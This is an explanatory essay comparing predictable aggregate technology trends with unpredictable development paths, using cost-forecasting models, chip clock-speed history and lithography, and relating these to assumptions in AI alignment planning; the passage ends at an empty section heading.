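# Predictable technology trends, unpredictable paths, and what the difference means for AI alignment planning

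## What a trend forecast says and what a path forecast says

Technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate what machines will cost, what they will be able to do, when they will arrive and who will supply them. A trend forecast projects a broad measure, such as the price of solar power or the number of transistors on a computer chip. A path forecast predicts particulars, such as which device will win a market or what year it will go on sale. The difference matters for AI safety because much safety work helps only if companies build AI in a certain way or at a certain speed.

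"Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not," said Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the technology magazine Wired, in Smithsonian Magazine's interview *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*. He said the same of the internet and Twitter. He compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where anyone can predict that a drop will run downhill but nobody can predict its course. He told Newsweek that products and particular institutions are "completely unpredictable" and that he does not try to predict them. In a passage of his book *The Inevitable* that Ogilvy (2017) quotes in *The Future According to Kevin Kelly*, he also rejects the idea that every rerun of civilisation would end with teenagers tweeting in 2016.

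Kelly had set out his evidence in a 2009 essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876, and at least three other people had already made working models. Two historians list 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Kelly argues that if one inventor had died young, another would have invented the telephone or the bulb at about the same time. He does not think an invention's specific form is inevitable, such as the carbonised bamboo filament in a light bulb.

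To explain why, he borrows an example from the inventor Danny Hillis, in which ten thousand people have the idea for an invention. One in ten sees how it might work, one in ten of those thinks through the details, one in ten of those gets a design to run for long, and finally one person gets the invention adopted. With these figures, which are illustrative and not measured, somebody is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that it will be Edison is about one in ten thousand. An idea becomes harder to predict with each step towards a finished product.

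The evidence supports a weaker claim than "inevitable." Simultaneous invention shows that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but not that a forecaster could have described it in 1850, before the parts it needed existed. Kelly grants that a real proof would require running history more than once. His nearest substitute is prehistory, when the continents developed largely apart. He compared 53 early inventions that people made in each of three separate regions and found that the order was much the same everywhere, with a correlation of 0.93. But a shared order does not give dates. By Kelly's own account, West Africans developed steel centuries before the Chinese, and people in the Americas put wheels on toys but never on carts. A review of his earlier book *What Technology Wants* in American Scientist criticized this belief that the direction of technology's growth is predetermined. A forecaster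 would need to check case by case whether a given technology has a steady direction at all.

### Aggregate trends and paths

Kelly's contrast is hard to check as it stands. "Telephone" is a very broad category and "iPhone" is a single product. The smartphone falls between them, and Kelly doesn't place it on either side. A forecaster could also choose the category after seeing what people bought. A forecast can be marked right or wrong later only if it gives a number or names something specific.

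An aggregate trend is how a broad measure, such as cost per watt or transistors per chip, changes over time. A forecast that solar power will cost half as much in ten years is right if the cost halves by then, regardless of which factory or material made it cheaper. Moore's law (steady improvement per year) and Wright's law (steady improvement per doubling of total production) are rules of thumb for making such forecasts from past measurements.

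A path is the particular way in which a trend comes about. Its four parts are timing, design, leading organisation and route to users. Timing means the date when a given device or ability arrives. A trend forecast also includes dates, but these are for when the measure will reach given values. A forecaster who goes from "computing will cost a tenth as much by 2010" to "people will make video calls by 2010" must also judge how cheap computing has to be and what else has to be in place.

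AT&T's 1993 advertising campaign illustrates all four. Each advertisement asked whether the viewer had ever done some futuristic thing, then promised "you will, and the company that will bring it to you: AT&T" (Android Authority, 2018). The advertisements showed digital maps in cars, live video on telephones and kiosks selling concert tickets. Twenty-five years later, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED observed that almost every promise had come true, though not quite as AT&T had pictured it.

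- On timing, the slogan gave no dates. By the count in *With Innovation, You Will* (2025), the advertisements showed 14 technologies, and the last of them came into use only in 2025, 32 years after the campaign.
- On design, AT&T imagined a holidaymaker sending a fax from the beach. People do send documents from beaches, but they use phones and email, and the portable fax machine went nowhere.
- The leading organisation was the one part that AT&T named outright, and there it did badly. Gizmodo's *AT&T Predicts Future Technologies in 1993, Doesn’t Deliver Them* passed on a reader's verdict that none of the products came from AT&T. KQED was more cautious and wrote that other companies brought many of them to market.
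- As for the route to users, the ticket kiosk assumed that buyers would walk to a machine in a public place. Most now buy through a website or an app, on a device they already own.

The campaign shows how a forecast can be right about what people will be able to do and wrong about nearly everything a business would need to know. It is poor evidence about forecasting in general, since journalists went back to it because so much of it had come true. The campaign also shows why a complete path forecast is hard to get right. If a forecaster had an even chance on each of the four parts, and the parts were independent, all four would be right one time in sixteen.

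One trend can also fit several paths that exclude each other. In his talk *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly predicts that people will keep making machines smarter and put that intelligence into everything. Against his own advice, he then gets specific and says that engineers will make AI systems "very, very specific", each good at its own kind of thinking. Yet *The Inevitable*, in another passage that Ogilvy quotes, predicts that two or three companies will dominate the field with large general-purpose systems. Both predictions fit the trend toward smarter machines, but a regulator would prepare quite differently for ten thousand narrow tools than for two or three general systems.

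### How much to prepare, and what to prepare

Roughly, a trend forecast helps a planner decide how much to prepare, and a path forecast helps the planner decide what to prepare. A planner usually needs both. For example, a concert promoter in 1993 who believed that the cost of handling a sale electronically would keep falling had enough reason to sign shorter leases on box offices, train fewer counter staff and set money aside for new equipment. But to decide whether to spend that money on kiosks, the promoter also needed to know how electronic sales would reach buyers. A wrong guess would have left unused machines in a shopping centre.

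The two kinds of forecast overlap somewhat. A trend that points to very large changes may justify preparing for several paths at once, which is already a decision about what to do. A path can also affect the amount, because a technology that arrives through one company's software update leaves less time to react than one that needs new factories in every country.

The path matters too, as Kelly recognizes. His *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how, during the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out the formula for calculating how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. Four teams treated it only as theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. The discovery was about as inevitable as a discovery can be, but for people alive in 1945, it mattered more who acted on it.

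### The same distinction in AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems use their abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines it broadly enough that the intentions could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

The systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on the strengths of a vast number of connections between simple units. Training sets those strengths. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data by predicting text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This later training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise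 it for outputs they do not want. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A paradigm is the general method by which the leading companies build their systems, which at present is to pretrain large neural networks on data and then train them further. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, smooth or sudden.

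*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, contains a nearly pure trend forecast. It projects effective compute, which is the computation available to AI developers, adjusted for improvements in software. Each year, computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold increase per year. Ten years at that rate would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion.

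Small errors in the rate compound. If the true figure were fivefold a year, ten years would bring a factor of about ten million, a thousand times less. Even with an accurate figure, we would not know what kind of system will use that computation or how much more capable it will be. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might move beyond human level: more scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. Of these, they think only scaling has past data that could be used to fit a forecasting model. They say the changes from a true paradigm shift would be "near impossible" to predict.

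The risk of betting on the current paradigm depends on how broadly one describes it. Genewein and colleagues describe it narrowly, as pretraining one particular type of neural network on human-generated data, followed by several stages of further training. They would count a move to pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible shift. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses a much wider description that would include such a move: more computation and data, learning and search to exploit them, and better algorithms. As with Hillis's funnel, the wider description is more likely to hold but gives a safety researcher less to work with.

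The details can also change quickly while the trend continues. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes pretraining as the stage that uses the most computation. By June, Genewein and colleagues were reporting that later training stages had started to match and overtake pretraining in computation.

Safety planners have to work before the path is known. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists its assumptions, and several of them concern the path. On design, it assumes that developers will keep to the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. On organisations, its defences against misuse assume that dangerous abilities will appear in leading models from centralised developers, though it concedes that this assumption may fail. It also assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly while computation and research effort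 grow smoothly, though AI may speed up its own development. It makes no assumption about timing and aims for measures that developers could put in place at any point. The paper justifies making such assumptions on the grounds that nobody can design effective protection without some basic model of how companies will build AI. Some writers dispute this and hold that one can predict where AI will end up without knowing the path.

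Which technology forecasts held and which failed, and does the difference match Kelly's distinction between broad measures and particular products? If paths are as hard to foresee as he believes, what should people do when their safety work has to assume a particular one?

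## How cost and performance trends are forecast, and how large the errors are

Kelly's view that broad measures are predictable is easiest to test on cost, because researchers have yearly cost records for dozens of products and can compare percentage changes across products as different as beer and transistors. They usually forecast costs with one of two formulas.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

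Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its generalised form, for the cost of any technology, Moore's law is:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here e is about 2.718, and μ (mu) is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. A constant percentage change in cost is a constant step in its logarithm, so the forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

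Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It replaces the calendar with cumulative production, which is the number of units that all makers have ever produced:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so the cost falls when ω (omega) is below zero. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, which means each doubling cut the cost by 23%.

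The choice between the formulas matters for policy. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of how much is produced. If production itself lowers costs, as Wright's law suggests, a government can make solar power cheaper sooner by paying for more panels.

Past data rarely show whether costs depend on time or on cumulative production. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by a constant amount r each year, then costs that follow Wright's law also fall by a constant percentage each year. The yearly change in log cost is μ = ω × r, where ω is the change in log cost per unit increase in log cumulative production. In the solar data, ω was −0.38 and r was 0.318, which gives μ = −0.121. Lafond and colleagues got the same value when they measured the yearly change directly.

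Cumulative production often grows steadily because a running total evens out good and bad years. By the approximation in the same paper, if annual production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of annual production. Products whose output stalled or jumped would help to distinguish the two laws, but the database used in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had too few of them. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a lower price can increase sales and therefore production.

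### Cost as a random walk

How far off do such forecasts tend to be? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the long-run trend. The noise is a random shock each year, and its standard deviation, K, measures how large the shocks usually are. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. For example, if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. A forecaster who fits one straight line through the whole history would instead expect the price to drop back to the line.

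Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies with hindcasts, in which a researcher forecasts past costs without using them to fit the model. They took six consecutive years of costs for a technology and calculated the five yearly changes. They used the average change to estimate μ and the spread of the changes to estimate K. They then extended the trend up to 20 years ahead, compared it with actual costs, and repeated the process from a starting point one year later. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

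The errors have two sources. Future shocks add up, and their variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, τ (tau). The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast. Its contribution therefore grows with the square of τ, though it shrinks as the number of past yearly changes, m, increases. Together they give:

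error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula adjusts for each technology's volatility and for the forecast horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could put errors for milk and memory chips on one scale and pool them.

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter, θ (theta), for the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's change. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at almost every horizon up to 20 years.

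They chose 0.63 because it fitted these errors, while their estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The width of the error bars therefore depends partly on the data used to test them. Still, a single adjustable number would probably not have fitted 20 horizons at once if the errors grew very differently.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used longer records, which suggests that most drifts were fairly steady. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so fast improvement alone is a reason to expect large forecast errors. The shock size, K, was 0.02 for milk, whose cost fell by about 2% a year, and 0.38 for memory chips, whose cost fell by more than a third a year.

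### A ten-year forecast

Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by 0.10 a year with a K of 0.15, close to Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules. A forecaster has 21 annual prices, which give 20 yearly changes, and wants to forecast the cost in ten years.

The central forecast is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/20) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. One standard deviation either side gives a range from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or 21% to 66% of today's cost. If the model is right, the cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling in that range.

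Future shocks account for two-thirds of this variance, and uncertainty about the drift accounts for the other third. Even an unlimited record of past prices would narrow the range only to between 23% and 59%.

The calculation matches the paper's formula for the case where the forecaster knows K exactly. In practice K is an estimate too, and Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). Here that is 19/17, an increase of 12%. Their correction for autocorrelation makes a bigger difference. It replaces τ + τ²/m, which is 15 in this example, with:

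[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ at 0.63, this is about 27. The central forecast stays at 37%, but the variance rises to 0.61 and the range widens to 17–80%.

| | Simple random walk | With autocorrelation (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | 37% | 37% |
| Error variance | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| One-standard-deviation range | 21% to 66% | 17% to 80% |
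| Chance that the cost is higher than today | about 4% | about 10% |

Such a forecast gives a fairly confident answer about whether the technology will get cheaper, but not about when it will overtake a rival, so its usefulness depends on the decision. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor to solar modules that starts at a third of the price and on average gets no cheaper. The central forecasts cross after about 11 years, but at that point the chance that solar is cheaper is only one-half. The crossing could easily come several years earlier or later, even if the estimated trend is exactly right.

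### Comparing six formulas

Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They tried Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and a formula in which cost depends on annual production, to capture economies of scale. The other two formulas combined Wright's law with annual production and Wright's law with Moore's law. To test each formula, they fitted it to the data up to a given year and measured the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

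Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A combination of the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a formula has enough adjustable parameters to match chance variation in past data.

They found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% (0.025) per year of horizon, on top of an initial error. This is not the same as a cost forecast drifting off by 2.5% a year. Their solar forecast, made from data up to 2009, shows how large the errors in cost can be. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error was thus a factor of two after 11 years and about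 five after 21.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A planner would therefore gain more from knowing how erratic a particular technology's past has been than from choosing the best law.

### Experts against models

The usual alternative is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked both approaches against actual costs in 2019. They took expert forecasts from structured surveys and generated their own with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, using only data from before each forecast date. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies compared as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore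 wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though the experts' earlier ranges had often missed the actual cost.

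But both approaches were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors were correlated, and the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. The forecasts also covered ten years at most. The result is good evidence against relying on expert cost estimates for clean energy in that decade, but weaker evidence that models are more accurate in general.

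Other comparisons also show that experts underestimated cost declines, at least for clean energy. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power became cheaper much faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted. When the researchers surveyed experts again in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were half the old ones. Experts also forecast that batteries for electric trucks would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. Energy modellers made similar mistakes about solar power.

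Experts may be more useful when they assess a technology's design than when they forecast its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much builders must customise it. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how quickly the cost will fall. In tests on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method is meant for new technologies, which have little past cost data for models to use.

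### Which technologies enter the datasets

All these results depend on which products researchers can find data for. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded any product that makers abandoned sooner. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published examples of falling costs, and they warn of a "strong sample bias". Analysts are more likely to publish a cost curve when the cost has fallen smoothly.

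Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but they judged each technology on its full record, which a forecaster halfway through would not have had. Their error bars are therefore conditional on the forecaster having already picked a technology that will turn out to improve.

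The mix of products is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies they kept, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The oil crisis began the next year and raised the price of oil, a raw material for many of these products, so the data omit a period that could have been a hard test of the forecasts.

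### When the future differs from the past

Another weakness of forecasts under Wright's law is that they require a forecast of production. Lafond and colleagues avoided this problem in their hindcasts of 51 technologies by using actual production figures for the forecast years. Even with this advantage, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law. For their solar forecast, they assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate, although most specialists at the time expected growth to slow.

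Forecasts of space launch costs depend heavily on such an assumption. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The projection assumes that payload to orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, its average between 2010 and 2025. Someone who expects demand for satellites to level off should expect a higher cost than $300, even if they accept Wright's law.

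Forecasters who use Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. A maker of one type of electrolysis cell may or may not learn from factories that make a rival type, or from factories in another country. *The structure of technological learning* found that different reasonable choices led to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production. Error bars based on only one of these choices leave out this uncertainty.

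Some trends slow down or reverse. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, expects solar power to keep getting cheaper but thinks that onshore wind may soon reach a minimum cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) recounts that the price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, but that Ford then moved on to better cars that cost more. The product had changed, so "cost per car" no longer measured the same thing. The cost of building coal power plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

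Nuclear power is the most important counterexample to the expectation that new energy technologies get cheaper. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells found their first practical use, on a satellite. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. But electricity from new American nuclear plants, counting construction costs, generally became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

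The direction of the trend in nuclear costs is clearer than its speed. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of these costs rose by 0.13 a year, which means costs rose about 14% a year. Over the 20 years of their series, that would be roughly a twelvefold increase, but elsewhere in the paper they describe a twofold or threefold rise. One possible reason for the gap is that they estimate drift from only the first and last values in a series, so one unusually cheap or expensive year at either end can distort the estimate.

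The random-walk method can also project rising costs. After several years of rising nuclear costs, it would have projected further rises, and it might well have done better than the experts. In 1956, though, there was no price record to extrapolate when governments and utilities had to decide whether to build the first plants.

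## Computer chips, where transistor counts held and clock speeds did not

Chip makers in 2002, unlike the first builders of nuclear plants, had two long records to extrapolate, and both rose steeply. One was the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches that process information) on a chip. The other was clock speed, the rate of the timing signal that paces a processor's work, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of ticks a second.

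Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors and ran at 108 kHz, according to slides from Intel (2003). The Pentium 4 of late 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. By these figures, transistor counts and clock speeds had both doubled about every two years for 29 years. A forecaster who knew only these two records would have had little reason to trust one trend more than the other.

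### Forecasts for 2010

In March 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, told a trade show in Washington that the typical desktop computer would have a 30 GHz processor by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). A month later he added a figure of 10 billion transistors, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). But IT World Canada reported that he gave figures of 15 GHz and 1 billion transistors in a Tokyo speech around the same time.

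| | Clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger's better-known forecast for 2010 | 30 GHz | 10 billion |
| His Tokyo forecast for 2010 | 15 GHz | 1 billion |
| Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2010 (Core i7-980X) | 3.3 GHz | 1.17 billion |

Both figures in the better-known forecast were eight or nine times too high for a desktop chip. Even Intel's largest server chip that year had 2.3 billion transistors, far short of 10 billion. The two errors had different causes. Gelsinger missed on transistors because his forecast was far above the trend. To get from 42 million transistors to 10 billion by 2010, Intel would have had to double the count about every 15 months. It doubled the count about every two years, as Moore's law predicted, and the Tokyo forecast was close to right.

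His clock speed forecast was slightly below the trend. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 2.4 GHz in April 2002, and doubling every two years would have taken it to 38 GHz by 2010. The trend did not continue. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and Semiconductor Engineering reported ten years later that standard commercial chips had still not doubled that speed.

An earlier Intel forecast was also right about transistor count but wrong about clock speed. AnandTech reported that Intel expected processors with at least 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz. Intel's Core 2 Duo of 2008 had 410 million transistors and ran at about 3 GHz.

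### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

For about three decades, chip makers could raise clock speeds without making chips much harder to cool, thanks to a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The rule, called Dennard scaling, is to shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same proportion. Smaller transistors switch faster and use less power, so a chip of the same size can hold more of them and give off the same heat.

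The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is roughly the charge the circuit must move for each volt. Naffziger (2006) adds a term for leakage, the current that flows even when a transistor is meant to be off. The table below leaves out leakage. It shows what happens when engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

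| | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage falls to 0.85 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Power per unit of chip area | about 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The first column shows Dennard scaling. The second column uses a figure from *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), which reported that voltage was by then falling only to 0.85 of its previous value with each generation.

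Engineers could not keep cutting the voltage because of leakage. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold must fall too or the transistor becomes slow, and each cut in the threshold multiplies the leakage. In the projections in Kahng's slides, the supply voltage for fast processors halves from 1.2 to 0.6 volts between 2001 and 2010, while leakage for a given width of transistor rises 300-fold.

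Engineers knew about these limits well in advance. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not shrink with everything else. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart comparing the heat per square centimetre of a chip with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle.

Engineers did not know which workarounds would succeed. One kind of leakage passed through insulation that had become only a few atoms thick. They hoped to replace this insulation with a thicker layer of another material that had the same electrical effect. Kahng's slides put this change in 2007 or later for fast processors, and Intel made it in 2007. Nobody found an equally good way to keep lowering the voltage. In ITRS's *IRC Overview* (2013), transistors that work on a different principle and might need a much lower voltage were still a research topic.

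Transistor counts kept rising because chip makers could shrink transistors without running them faster. They used the extra transistors for memory and for more cores, each a separate processor. If a designer cuts a core's voltage and clock speed by 20% each, its switching power falls to 0.8³, or 51%, of the original, so two such cores use about as much power as one original core. Together they can do up to 1.6 times as much work, if software can divide the work between them.

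### The industry roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a joint plan by the chip industries of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It set out 15 years of technical requirements so that makers of chips, materials and equipment could prepare for the same generation at the same time. People sometimes summarise its record by saying that its forecast for clock speed growth fell from 41% a year in 2001 to 4% in 2013.

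The roadmap's own tables show slower growth than 41% a year. That rate is a doubling every two years, the trend that the 2001 edition abandoned. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, reproduced that edition's figures, which were 1.7 GHz in 2001, 5.2 GHz in 2005, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. They imply growth of 32% a year until 2005 and about 17% a year afterwards.

| Edition | Forecast growth in clock speed | Reason for the change |
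|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | 41% a year | Continuation of the past trend |
| 2001 | 32% a year to 2005, then about 17% | Designers could not keep shortening the work done in each tick |
| 2007 | 8% a year | A limit of 130 watts per chip |
| 2011 and 2013 | 4% a year | Leakage |

*The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) gives the reasons for the later cuts. Before the 2001 cut, only half of the growth in clock speed had come from faster transistors. The rest came from designers splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors per clock cycle. By 2001 they were close to the point where further splitting would lose more time than it saved.

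The roadmap identified one problem in time but still forecast far too much growth. Its figure for 2010 was more than three times the speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip and more than twice the 5.2 GHz of IBM's fastest mainframe chip. Not every industry figure was too high. A roadmap table in slides by Rusu (2001), an Intel engineer, gave 2.7 GHz in 2008 for signals that cross the whole chip, which are slower than those within one part of it. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year ran at 3.2 GHz.

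The roadmap's numbers may also not have been forecasts. The 2013 overview describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. The roadmap marked in red any target that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, and it warned readers not to treat those numbers as bound to come true. Kahng admits that clock speeds were already visibly flattening when his group chose 8% growth in 2007. The group feared that a forecast of zero growth would stall innovation that other products needed.

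Transistor counts stayed on trend partly because the chip industry organised itself to keep them there. Gelsinger called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy in his Washington speech, and more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap. But coordination was not enough to sustain every trend, since the same industry tried to keep clock speeds rising and failed.

### Lithography

To keep shrinking transistors, chip makers needed to print finer patterns. In lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The finest pattern of repeating lines that it can print in one exposure is, in theory:

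half the distance between lines = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In the early 2000s the newest machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The industry planned to move to 157 nm and then to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm.

Chipmakers never made the step to 157 nm light. Ordinary lens glass absorbs too much light at that wavelength, so the machines needed lenses made of calcium fluoride crystal. Kahng's 2002 slides list the crystal's cost, quality and manufacturing yield among the unsolved problems. Intel dropped 157 nm from its plans in May 2003, and the rest of the industry soon gave it up.

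Engineers instead put water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. This raised the highest practical numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. By the formula above, the limit for 193 nm light fell from 52 nm to 36 nm, below the 42 nm that its planned replacement, 157 nm light, would have reached without immersion. For still finer patterns, chip makers printed some of the lines in one exposure and the lines between them in another.

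EUV arrived many years late. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that in the mid-1990s the roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005. An American research consortium led by Intel aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototypes in 2006 and its first production system in 2013. Samsung and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC began shipping the first products made with EUV in 2019.

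EUV was delayed partly because the machine was hard to build. It makes its light by hitting 50,000 drops of tin a second with a laser. The delay was also partly because immersion and repeated exposures, though expensive, worked well enough to make EUV less urgent. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip that needs nine lithography steps with EUV needs 34 with the older light.

Sceptics did no better than optimists. In 1986, reviewers of an early American proposal said that chips would never need features as small as 100 nm. A keynote speaker in 2005 predicted that nobody would ever make a profit from a wafer printed with EUV. Experts also misjudged which method would win. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions.

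### Who lost by betting on the path

ASML, Nikon and Canon had developed 157 nm lithography machines, and their suppliers had invested in growing large calcium fluoride crystals. Much of that work was no longer needed after chip makers cancelled the move to 157 nm.

The two Japanese firms also backed other methods that failed. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon pursued electron-beam lithography until 2005. Both moved on to EUV, but Canon had quit by 2009 and Nikon quit in 2011. They had led worldwide sales of lithography machines in the mid-1990s. According to VerWey, Japanese firms now have about 10% of the market and ASML has about 90%, including all of the EUV market.

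ASML won despite some wrong bets, including a joint venture in electron beams that it closed in 2001. It could afford them partly because other organisations shared the cost of developing EUV. American government laboratories did much of the early research, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML's work. Intel provided $4 billion of that, yet it did not sell processors made with EUV until 2023, four years after its rivals.

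Intel was also wrong about clock speed. It had said the Pentium 4 design could reach around 10 GHz, according to IT World Canada, but the design peaked at 3.8 GHz. In 2004 Intel cancelled the planned successor and turned to chips with several cores.

Until the mid-2000s, a program written for a single processor ran faster on each new chip without any changes. Software developers then had to adapt, because extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a quarter of the work must run in sequence, eight cores make the program 2.9 times as fast, and more cores can never make it more than four times as fast. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) reported that makers of networking chips could no longer meet demand by raising the speed of a single core, and that using several cores well would take more investment in software.

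### How far the transistor trend has slowed
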